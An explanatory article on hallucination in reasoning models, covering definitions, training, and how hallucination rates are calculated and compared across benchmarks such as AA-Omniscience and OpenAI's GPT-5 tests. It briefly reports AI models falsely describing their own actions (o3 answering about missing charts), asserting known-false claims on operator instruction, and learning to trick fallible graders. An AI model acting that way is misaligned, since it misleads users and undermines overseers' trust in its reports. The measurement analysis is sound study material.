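# Hallucination in reasoning models: what reliability claims mean and how they are measured

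## What counts as a hallucination, and what a reasoning model does

Large language models are the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers call a model's output a hallucination when it presents as fact something that is false or that lacks the support the task requires. Since late 2024, developers have offered reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers commonly say these models make up fewer things than their predecessors, especially on hard questions.

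OpenAI made one such claim when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a hallucination rate "65% smaller" than that of o3, the company's previous reasoning model.

To interpret that number, a reader needs to know which errors OpenAI counted, what it divided them by, which prompts it used, which tools the models had, who judged the answers, and which model served as the comparison. OpenAI counted both minor and major factual errors, and its rate is the percentage of factual claims that contain one. The prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the models could search the web. The judge was another language model with web access, and people who assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the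 judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The chart behind the claim, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 4.5% of the new model's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% of o3's.

A different choice on any of these points gives a different headline figure. For the same two models, the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers without web search fell only from 46% to 40%. These figures are easy to confuse. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here*, an enthusiastic commentary on the launch, illustrates the 65% reduction with 4.8% and 22%, which are the shares of responses behind the 78% figure.

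Both models are now old, but claims of the same form keep appearing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a reduction of roughly 60% on three sets of deliberately difficult prompts, and warns that the rates do not describe ordinary use. The Next Web (2026) reports a fall from 12.2% to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, relays benchmark results in which Google's model was the least likely to hallucinate. Comparing these figures with one another, or with the 65%, requires asking the same questions again.

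### Several failures under one name

Researchers have used "hallucination" to mean different things. In early research on text generation, it meant output that was unfaithful to a source document. With large language models, the term came to include false claims about the world, and later conflicts with instructions or logic. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues audited papers from five major conferences that had the word in their titles. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

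OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models." *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, instead defines hallucination as content that lacks support under the task's stated frame of reference. The definition at the head of this section combines the two. Under this combined definition, a true statement can be a hallucination if the task was to rely on a particular document and the document does not contain it. A wrong guess that the model plainly labels as a guess is not a hallucination, because the model has not stated it as fact.

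At least four different failures fit this definition:

- A false fact. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, who is one of them. It gave three different titles, all wrong.
- A statement that a supplied document does not support. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a company's annual report, and the summary includes the chief executive's age. The age may be correct, but if the report never mentions it, the summary has failed at its task.
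- An invalid step in reasoning. Yu and colleagues describe a model that needed the remainder when 1024 is divided by 33. The remainder is 1. The model wrote 29, made three more errors of the same sort, and multiplied the wrong numbers together.
- A false report of the model's own actions. OpenAI took CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and removed all the images. In 87% of cases o3 responded in a way that OpenAI classed as deceptive, when the honest response was that there was no chart to look at.

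These failures need different remedies. Web search may well prevent the invented dissertation, but it doesn't help with the arithmetic. A model can also reason flawlessly from a premise it made up. A rate that covers only false facts therefore doesn't measure how often the other failures occur.

Models can state false facts for different reasons. To distinguish them, Kim and colleagues propose rewording the question without adding hints and checking whether the model ever answers correctly. If it does, the model had access to the fact and misapplied it. They compare this to people who know that Noah built the ark but answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. If no rewording works, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach, and they use the word "confabulation" only for these cases. The labels depend on how many rewordings the researcher tries, though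 in their experiments the labels settled after about ten.

### False statements and deception

The same false statement can be a hallucination or a lie. According to Yu and colleagues, calling it a lie requires evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation, and a false answer does not provide that evidence, even when the model repeats it or contradicts itself. The model may lack the fact or have drawn a bad inference, or training may have rewarded confident answers. To show deception, an investigator would need further evidence, for example that the model had access to the right information and that its answer changed when its incentives did.

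Some cases are close to the line between hallucination and deception. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure. This is more than ignorance, but it does not show that the model meant to mislead. "Hallucination" seems more clearly the wrong word for a behavior Anthropic reports in Claude Mythos 5.1. That model was more likely than recent Claude models to follow operators' instructions to assert claims it knew to be false, when it judged them to be low in harm.

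OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, whether or not the model had a goal in doing so. The "deception rates" in its system cards therefore include many false reports of actions that also fit the definition of hallucination, such as the answers about missing charts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts its tests for false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification and ongoing background work under deception rather than in its chapter on hallucinations.

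### How developers make a reasoning model

Every reasoning model begins as an ordinary language model, which learns in pretraining to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false. A large model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows regular patterns, but an arbitrary fact that appears only once or twice, such as a stranger's birthday, follows no pattern the model could learn.

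Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are examples of the responses they want. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Often the score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is judged correct. In mathematics, for example, an answer might score 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" then scores the same as a wrong answer, and a lucky guess scores as much as a careful derivation. Developers can also reward individual steps, but steps are harder to check.

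A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model was an early and influential example, found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages. Training the model on demonstrations first fixed these problems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this combination of demonstrations and reinforcement learning as the dominant approach.

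Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. In some of the experiments that Hu and colleagues review, the model before this training matched the reasoning model when given enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that the training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Other experiments found solutions that the earlier model never produced. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, there is little reason to expect it to supply facts that pretraining left out, though it could still teach a model to make better use of the facts it has.

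### What the extra text does

Before answering a question, a reasoning model writes intermediate text called a reasoning trace. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the trace works rather like scratch paper. The model can split the problem into parts, try a method, check the result against the question and go back if it does not fit. Longer traces take more computation, and many products let the user choose how much to use. Some also run several lines of reasoning in parallel.

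However, a longer trace does not necessarily contain more checking. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the reflective passages of a trace mostly confirmed the answer the model had already reached and rarely changed it. Yu and colleagues point out that a longer trace offers more opportunities for both error and correction. Which effect is larger has to be measured, and it may differ between a calculation the model can redo and a date it can only recall.

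Developers show reasoning traces to users in full, in summary or not at all. If the trace is hidden, an outsider can check the answer but cannot find the step that went wrong. Even a full trace is text that the model generated and may not reflect what determined the answer, so it also needs checking, however fluent it is.

### Abstention and calibration

A model can also avoid error by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. OpenAI compared two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 24 correctly and 75 wrongly, and abstained on 1. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 correctly and 26 wrongly, and abstained on 52. The older model gave slightly more correct answers but almost three times as many wrong ones.

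A model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory, so it gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who asked.

A model needs some measure of its own uncertainty to abstain at the right moments. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each is well calibrated if about 80 are correct, and overconfident if only 60 are. OpenAI argues that calibration can be easier to achieve than accuracy, because a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know", whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is. A well-calibrated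 model can still make bad decisions, such as giving an answer despite low confidence in it.

### Reliability on hard problems

For trivia, these ideas cover most of what a user wants to know, because the answer is right, wrong or absent, and how the model reached it doesn't matter. Harder problems need a wider notion of reliability, partly because a right answer can rest on a wrong argument. For example, striking out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method fails for almost every other fraction. An outcome reward would give this response full credit. The response is good enough for a user who wanted only the value, but useless to one who wanted a proof or a method to reuse. A low rate of false claims can also mislead, since an argument with 99 sound steps and one invalid step has an error rate of 1% but may prove nothing.

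Sometimes the best response is "I could not solve this." A request may be impossible, lack a necessary file, or exceed what the model can do. OpenAI says it gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting this. Such an admission leaves a user who asked a trivia question without one small fact, but after hours of work on a research problem it may be the most valuable thing the model can report, because an expert can take days to uncover a false claim of success.

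One view is that reasoning training reduces hallucination because models learn to check their work and recognise their mistakes. OpenAI's results for GPT-5 appear to support this. A second view is that reasoning training does not reduce hallucination, or even increases it. Hu and colleagues see growing evidence for this, although they note a dispute over models trained on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. A third view is that scoring rules are the main cause of hallucination, because models will keep guessing as long as tests and training rewards favour a guess over an admission of ignorance.

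## How a hallucination rate is measured and calculated

To measure a hallucination rate, an evaluator chooses a set of prompts, decides which tools the model may use and how long it may reason, collects and grades the answers, and divides one count by another. Each of these steps can change the result by more than the gap between two competing models' rates. The division probably causes the most confusion, because at least three different fractions are called "hallucination rate".

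### Choosing the prompts and the conditions

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on varied prompts, including SimpleQA, the ChatGPT-style prompts and two public benchmarks that require long answers. LongFact consists of questions, written by a language model, that require details about a particular person, place or other object, or about a broad concept. In FActScore, the model writes biographies of notable people. A model may do well on biographies and badly on obscure dates, and neither result necessarily matches how often its users see hallucinations.

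The difficulty of the questions greatly affects a model's score. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, removed the questions in its hallucination benchmark that had become too easy, and most models then scored lower. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's running table of results, attributes the lower scores to the new set of questions, not to a decline in the models.

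A model that can search the web can look up what it does not remember, so hallucination rates with and without search measure different abilities. OpenAI ran its long-answer tests both ways. In the runs without search, a model might write that it could find no reliable information on a topic when it had no means of looking. OpenAI told its grader to ignore such statements in those runs, even if they were false. That seems reasonable in a test of factual knowledge, but the rate without search therefore omits some false reports of the model's own actions.

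Reasoning models also have effort settings, which control how much text they write before they answer. In Artificial Analysis's (2026) main tests, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote about 11 times as much text at its highest setting as at its lowest, and its overall score rose from 58 to 66. Artificial Analysis lists each setting as a separate entry. When a developer compares a new model at full effort with an old one at low effort, part of the measured difference comes from the setting.

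Sometimes it isn't clear which model gave an answer. Anthropic's Fable models pass requests that trigger a safety filter to an older Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, this happened on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, including some from the hallucination benchmark. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers as Fable's. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. On a hallucination test, counting refusals instead of the older model's answers could improve Fable's score, since a refusal usually counts as an abstention, which isn't penalized.

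### Four ways to divide the same answers

Suppose an evaluator asks a model N short questions. The model answers c correctly and i incorrectly, and abstains on a. (Some tests also record p partly correct answers.) The evaluator can calculate at least four rates from these counts. The table gives these rates for two of OpenAI's GPT-5 models on SimpleQA, without web search.

| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
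|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 55% | 22% |
| Wrong-answer share | i / N | 40% | 26% |
| Error rate when answering | i / (N − a) | 42% | 54% |
| Wrong answers among misses | i / (N − c) | 89% | 33% |

OpenAI published only the accuracy and the wrong-answer share, which it called the "hallucination rate". The other two rows are based on the assumption that the models abstained whenever they were neither correct nor wrong. This would mean that gpt-5-thinking abstained on 5% of the questions and the mini model on 52%. Out of every 100 questions, the mini model would then have attempted 48 and got 26 wrong, which is 54% of its attempts and 33% of the 78 questions it did not answer correctly.

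The mini model looks better on wrong-answer share, with 26 wrong answers per 100 questions against the other model's 40. It looks worse on error rate when answering, because more than half of the answers it gives are wrong. It looks far better on wrong answers among misses, because it usually declines to answer when it cannot answer correctly.

All of these figures are correct, and which one matters depends on who is using it. A person deciding whether to believe an answer needs the error rate when answering. A company that runs a question-answering service and worries about how many falsehoods it sends out needs the wrong-answer share. Wrong answers among misses describes something closer to a disposition, which is how likely the model is to give a wrong answer instead of declining when it is not going to get a question right.

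The share of questions a model answers wrongly equals its error rate on the questions it attempts multiplied by the share it attempts. It also equals the wrong-answer rate among the questions it misses multiplied by the share it misses. A model that knows more can therefore give fewer wrong answers even if it is just as likely to guess when it does not know.

The older models in OpenAI's results show how much the measures can differ. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had an accuracy of 44% and a wrong-answer share of 52%. When it answered, it was wrong 54% of the time, the same rate as gpt-5-thinking-mini. But 93% of its misses were wrong answers, compared with 33% for the mini model. OpenAI's o3 answered 54% of the questions correctly and 46% wrongly. It abstained on almost none, so wrong answers made up about 100% of its misses. That figure would also have been 100% if o3 had answered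 99 questions out of 100 correctly and the other one wrongly.

A model can also get a perfect score on each measure without being useful. If it abstains on every question, its hallucination rate is zero, whether the evaluator divides wrong answers by all questions or only by those the model didn't answer correctly. If it answers only the question it is surest of, its error rate on attempted questions can also be zero. Guessing on every question, by contrast, doesn't lower accuracy and usually raises it. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy, or at least the share of questions the model attempted.

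### AA-Omniscience

Several of the hallucination rates in recent news coverage come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. To build it, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote 6,000 questions from official documentation and other well-recognized sources. The program tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard enough, and it rewrote or discarded ambiguous ones. For example, a draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the final version specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

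Models answer closed-book, from memory alone. Their instructions are to give only the answer and, if they do not know it, to make this clear because that is better than a wrong answer. Another language model then gives each answer one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct and 28.0 is incorrect. An answer of 25 is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

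The main result is an index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score:

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The score runs from −100, for a model that answers everything wrongly, to 100, for one that answers everything correctly. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. A model scores 0 if it gives as many correct answers as incorrect ones, or if it never answers. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested. The most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

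The benchmark also defines a "hallucination rate", the share of misses that are wrong answers: i / (p + i + a). Partial answers count as misses but not as hallucinations.

In the first results, only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort each answered 39% correctly. But of the questions each model did not answer correctly, Claude 4.1 Opus gave wrong answers to 48%, compared with 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5.

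Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), described this as less than a third of GPT-5's rate. The comparison is correct for this measure but easy to misread. Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions. Leaving partial answers aside, it was therefore wrong about 58% of the time when it answered. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 56%. A user who received an answer from either model had about the same reason to doubt it, although Haiku answered much less often.

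A model that guesses freely can also score well on the index if it answers enough questions correctly. Later that November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a score of 13, although its hallucination rate was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's, which more than offset its wrong guesses. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 similarly came first on the index and on accuracy, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article on its launch, ranks it fifteenth on the measure derived from the hallucination rate.

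Claude Fable 5.1's higher accuracy and more frequent guessing cancelled almost exactly in its index score. Artificial Analysis measured its accuracy at 67.2% and its hallucination rate at 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Fable 5. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives wrong-answer shares of 23.8% and 22.0%. Subtracting these from the accuracies gives an index of 43.4 for both models.

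As models improved, many of the questions no longer distinguished between them. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed these saturated questions from version 1.1, released in October 2026, along with the 600 it had published with the original version. It also added new questions and revised some that were ambiguous or contained errors. The new version has 3,000 questions. The company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. For example, a fall from 43 on the old version to 35 on the new one would not show whether the model had changed.

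### Two models with a claim to be the most reliable

As of December 5, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest net score on version 1.1 (67) and the highest accuracy (79%). Gemini 4 Carbon and an earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, are tied for the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

Fable's hallucination rate can be calculated from its percentage of correct answers and its net score. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so with 79% correct and a net score of 67, Fable answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers are about 57% of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Fable is at the top of the table, but its hallucination rate is much higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's, which is 4%.

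Fable does not necessarily give false answers fourteen times as often. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, makes a related mistake by writing that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time." The 4.2% is a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Its wrong answers are a smaller share of all questions, and the two shares would be equal only if it had answered nothing correctly.

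How rare can be worked out roughly. Voss also reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate among models with an accuracy of at least 45%, so its own accuracy is at least that high. It cannot be much above 65%, or its net score would have overtaken the 64 of Fable 5.2 at its third-best setting. Over 1,000 questions of this difficulty, the two models would therefore behave about as follows:

| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
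|---|---|---|
| Correct | 790 | 450 to 660 |
| Wrong | 120 | 14 to 23 |
| Partial or no answer | 90 | 325 to 525 |
| Error rate when answering (partial answers left out) | 13% | 2% to 5% |

Fable gives many more correct answers, but Gemini gives far fewer wrong ones, and an answer from Gemini is more likely to be right. Fable would be better for someone who can easily check each answer and mostly wants to get one. Someone who will act on answers without checking them would probably prefer Gemini, but would have to put up with a lot of refusals. Fable has the higher net score because the score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one. A user for whom a wrong answer does several times more harm than a correct one does good might rank Gemini higher.

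Even Artificial Analysis does not always weigh accuracy against hallucination in the same way. In its overall Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has twice the weight of the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate). Under that weighting, Gemini 4 Carbon would tie with Fable 5.2 at an accuracy of about 53%, but on the net score it would need about 68%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that the model ranked first on AA-Omniscience when the index first included it in late October, before Fable 5.2 came out.

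LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Its name suggests that it has 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is tiny by current standards. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to know more facts but do not consistently have lower hallucination rates. A very small model can thus score well by declining to answer nearly every question, though few people would call it reliable for that. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% rate is impressive because the model also answers about half or more of the questions correctly.

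### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation is hard to grade as simply right or wrong because it may be mostly right. The usual approach, which OpenAI takes from FActScore and LongFact, is to break the response into factual claims and check each one. The claim error rate is the number of false claims divided by the number of claims checked.

OpenAI's version has two steps. First, o3 reads the response and lists its factual claims as self-contained sentences. It leaves out anything imaginary, such as events in a story, and anything unrelated to the prompt, and lists a repeated claim only once. Second, OpenAI groups the claims in batches of ten, and another run of o3 searches the web for evidence, with at most three searches per claim. It marks each claim true, false or unsure. In the example OpenAI gives the model, a two-sentence description of Barack Obama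 yields six claims, among them that he is an attorney and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017.

The error rate depends on how the evaluator treats unsure claims and how many claims the response contains. Suppose a response contains 100 claims, of which 4 are false and 10 are marked unsure. The error rate is 4% if unsure claims count as correct, 14% if they count as errors, and 4.4% if the evaluator drops them. If a model adds ten obvious truths to a response that had two errors in ten claims, its error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the reader is no better off. Splitting one true sentence into five claims also lowers the rate.

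A reader often cares less about the average claim than about whether the whole response is safe to use. The response error rate is the number of responses with at least one error divided by the number of responses. It can be many times higher than the claim error rate. If each claim has a probability e of being false, and the errors are independent, a response with n claims contains at least one error with probability:

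1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 1% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, the probability that a 30-claim response contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. OpenAI tells its grader to expect up to 100 claims in a single response, and at that length the probability is about 63%. A developer whose model makes 30 claims per answer could therefore honestly describe it as 99% accurate or as wrong in more than a quarter of its answers.

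Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will probably get the birthplace, the career and the date of death wrong together. If 100 responses contain 30 claims each, and 30 of those 3,000 claims are false, the claim error rate is 1%. The response error rate is 1% if all the false claims are in one response, but 30% if each is in a different response. An evaluator therefore has to count the responses that contain an error, because that number can't be calculated from the claim error rate alone.

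For GPT-5, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of responses. These rates are close partly because the second excludes responses with only minor errors. If each response contained 30 independent claims, a 4.5% error rate per claim would put at least one error, major or minor, in about 75% of responses. The gap between the two rates also depends on how many claims a typical response contained and how much the errors clustered.

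### How far to trust the grader

Checking hundreds of thousands of claims by hand is impractical, so the grader is nearly always another language model. The measured hallucination rate therefore includes the grader's mistakes.

OpenAI's grader agreed with the people who checked its work 75% of the time, which is oddly low given an error rate of 4.5%. If only 1 claim in 20 is false, a grader that approved every claim would agree with a careful person about 95% of the time.

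The 25% disagreement between people and the grader is also hard to reconcile with the share of claims the grader marked as wrong, which was 4.5% for GPT-5 and 12.7% for o3. If people disagreed with the grader on 25% of similar claims, they must have marked at least 20% of GPT-5's claims and at least 12% of o3's as false. They would then have flagged at least about as many claims as the grader did. OpenAI concluded that the grader caught more real errors than people did, which could be true only if many of the people's flags were mistaken. Alternatively, the sample that people checked may have contained unusually many doubtful claims, in which case agreement on ordinary claims was probably much higher than 75% and the disagreement is less of a concern. If the sample was typical, either the grader or the people made too many mistakes for anyone to treat 4.5% as a precise level.

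The check also could not catch false statements that the grader overlooked, because people assessed only the claims that the grader had extracted.

Grader errors can distort a comparison between two models less than they distort an absolute rate, provided the grader is equally inaccurate with both. In the LongFact and FActScore tests, o3 was both the grader and one of the models under test, so equal accuracy was not guaranteed. A grader might miss errors that match its own false beliefs, although web search reduces that risk. If o3 was lenient towards its own errors, that made the older model look better and understated GPT-5's advantage.

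Grading errors matter more as models improve. If a grader catches 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 3% of true ones, a model with a real error rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 4.7%, and a model with a real rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 3.9%. The measured rate would fall by less than a fifth even though the real rate halved, because most of the 3.9% would be true claims that the grader wrongly rejected.

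Short answers are easier to grade because the grader only has to compare them with a reference answer. Someone still has to decide what counts as a match, and some of the rules Jackson and colleagues gave their grader are debatable. "1.5" is incorrect if the reference is the software version 1.5.0. Numbers must match to the last significant figure, yet one example accepts a height of 1.75 meters against a reference of 1.73. An answer of "I don't know" followed by two possible names counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right. This last rule is consistent with not counting openly labelled guesses as hallucinations, but it also means that a change in phrasing can lower a model's hallucination rate.

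Artificial Analysis has replaced the model that grades AA-Omniscience answers more than once. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives. In August 2026 the company switched from a later Gemini model to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, again citing agreement with human graders. Artificial Analysis (2026) called the effect small, since most models' Intelligence Index scores changed by less than a point and the largest increase was 2.7 points.

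The change of grader seems to have had a larger effect on the hallucination rate. In June, before the switch, The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55% and an index of 40 for Claude Fable 5, which together imply an accuracy of about 61% and a wrong-answer share of about 21%. By September its accuracy was 65.4% and its hallucination rate 63.6%, which implies a wrong-answer share of 22%. The share of wrong answers had barely changed, but about 4% more of the answers were marked correct, perhaps because the new grader accepted some that the old one had marked partial. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers not marked correct, so it rose by almost nine points as that second number fell.

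Claude Opus 5 shows a similar jump. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* put its hallucination rate at 50%, apparently before the switch. In August, Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 61% and an index of 37 for the model, which implies a hallucination rate of about 62%. Other changes in the testing may have contributed in both cases, so this doesn't prove that the grader was responsible. But it suggests that a ten-point difference between hallucination rates from different months may not reflect any difference between the models.

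Reference answers can also be wrong, and a model that gives the true answer is then marked wrong. Artificial Analysis corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors when it prepared version 1.1. Bad references affect the results of the most careful models most. If 1% of the reference answers in version 1.1 were wrong, that would be 30 of the 3,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has about 360 wrong answers, so 30 bad references would change its result little. Gemini 4 Carbon has between about 40 and 70, and bad references could account for a substantial part of them. A model that knew everything and answered every question would miss only the questions with bad references, but its hallucination rate would be 100%.

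Artificial Analysis publishes some of its benchmark's questions and keeps the rest private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the two sets. The correlation was 0.991, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie on a straight line, and the models scored on average only 0.2 points lower on the public questions. An outside researcher who has only the public set can therefore estimate a model's overall score quite closely. The comparison does not test whether the reference answers are right, because the company produced both sets in the same way and an error common to both would not lower the correlation. It also does not rule out that developers will train on the published questions. They had had little chance to do so at launch, so the comparison would have to be repeated later to detect such training.

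## The case that reasoning training makes models more reliable

A reasoning model can write down a guess, test it and replace it before the user sees anything, whereas a language model that answers at once can't revise its first guess. OpenAI has used the same words to describe this benefit in its reports on models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, saying that through training the models learn to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes." OpenAI doesn't quantify the benefit in that description, but there are good reasons to expect such training to reduce errors, and OpenAI's tests show large reductions.

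### How reasoning could prevent errors

The simplest benefit comes from trying a problem more than once. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems and attempts each one three times, with errors that are independent across attempts. At least two of the three attempts will be right on 78% of the problems. If the model answers only when all three agree, it will answer little more than a third of the problems, but at most about 7% of its answers will be wrong, since all three attempts fail on only 2.7% of problems. The real gain is smaller, because the same model makes every attempt and tends to repeat its errors. OpenAI offers a version of gpt-5-thinking that runs extra computation in parallel. It did not rerun its safety tests on that version because it expected similar results, so those tests don't measure how much the extra computation helps.

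A model can also check its work. It can substitute a solution back into the original equation, or find that a total contradicts an earlier figure. If it has web access, it can look up a doubtful fact. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to browse effectively for current information. It also trained the model to hallucinate less when relying on its own knowledge, because many developers build on OpenAI's models without giving them search.

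OpenAI also argues that reasoning lets a model follow specific guidelines. For example, a model might reason about a rule on disclosing failed searches before it replies.

Checking does little good, however, if training gives the model no incentive to report the problems it finds. Outcome rewards provide no such incentive, because admitting failure scores no better than a wrong answer. OpenAI acknowledges that reinforcement learning can teach models to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning traces show uncertainty. It responded by adding tasks that rewarded admitting failure.

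### What a self-check can achieve

How much a self-check helps depends mostly on how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. Suppose a model drafts answers to 100 questions, gets 60 right, then checks each draft and withdraws the ones that fail. The table compares two checks, both of which mistakenly withdraw 10% of the right drafts. All the numbers are invented.

| | No check | Check catches 70% of wrong drafts | Check catches 20% of wrong drafts |
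|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers given | 40 | 12 | 32 |
| Answers withdrawn | 0 | 34 | 14 |
| Error rate when answering | 40% | 18% | 37% |
| Wrong answers among misses | 100% | 26% | 70% |

The good check lets through 30% of the wrong drafts and 90% of the right ones, which cuts the ratio of wrong to right answers to a third. The poor check lets through 80% of the wrong drafts and 90% of the right ones, so the ratio hardly changes. A check that withdrew right and wrong drafts equally often would not change the error rate when answering, no matter how many drafts it withdrew. In the last row, the poor check lowers the hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, from 100% to 70%, yet a user has almost as much reason as before to doubt any answer the model gives.

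In the table, the good check makes the model withdraw six right answers. The model can more than make up for this loss by trying again instead of giving up. Suppose it retries the 34 withdrawn questions, gets half of them right, and applies the same check. About 15 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones get through, for a total of 69 right and 17 wrong. Accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, and the error rate when answering halves from 40% to 20%. This is the developers' strongest case, because the model becomes both more useful and more trustworthy.

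Mathematics suits this procedure because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and the check doesn't depend on whatever produced the answer. A model that has to factor 8,633 may need many attempts, but once it has 89 and 97, it can check them by multiplying. Programming has a similar advantage when the model can run its code.

Errors of recall are harder for a model to catch, because it checks its answer against the same memory that produced the mistake. If it gets a minor poet's birth year wrong, checking may reveal an inconsistency, such as a book published before she was born, but most wrong birth years contradict nothing else in the model's memory. Checking recall therefore resembles the check that catches 20% of errors. Web search helps because it supplies evidence from outside the model, although the model can still choose an unreliable page or misread a reliable one.

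This contrast between mathematics and recall is probably too simple. On SimpleQA's recall questions, without search, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 65% fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and 8% fewer right ones, as if a check had removed mostly wrong answers. So a model can sometimes detect that it doesn't know a fact, even if it can't verify the fact, though gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on 54% of the questions it attempted. Detecting this is perhaps easiest for a small model, which has never learned most of the answers. A larger model's remaining mistakes may more often come from confusing things it has learned, and these would be harder for it to detect.

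### The evidence from GPT-5

The developers' best-known result is that gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer errors per claim than o3 on production-like prompts and gave 78% fewer responses containing a major error. These prompts make the test more realistic than one built from trivia chosen to be hard for language models, which few people ask ChatGPT. The test's main weakness is that its grader makes mistakes.

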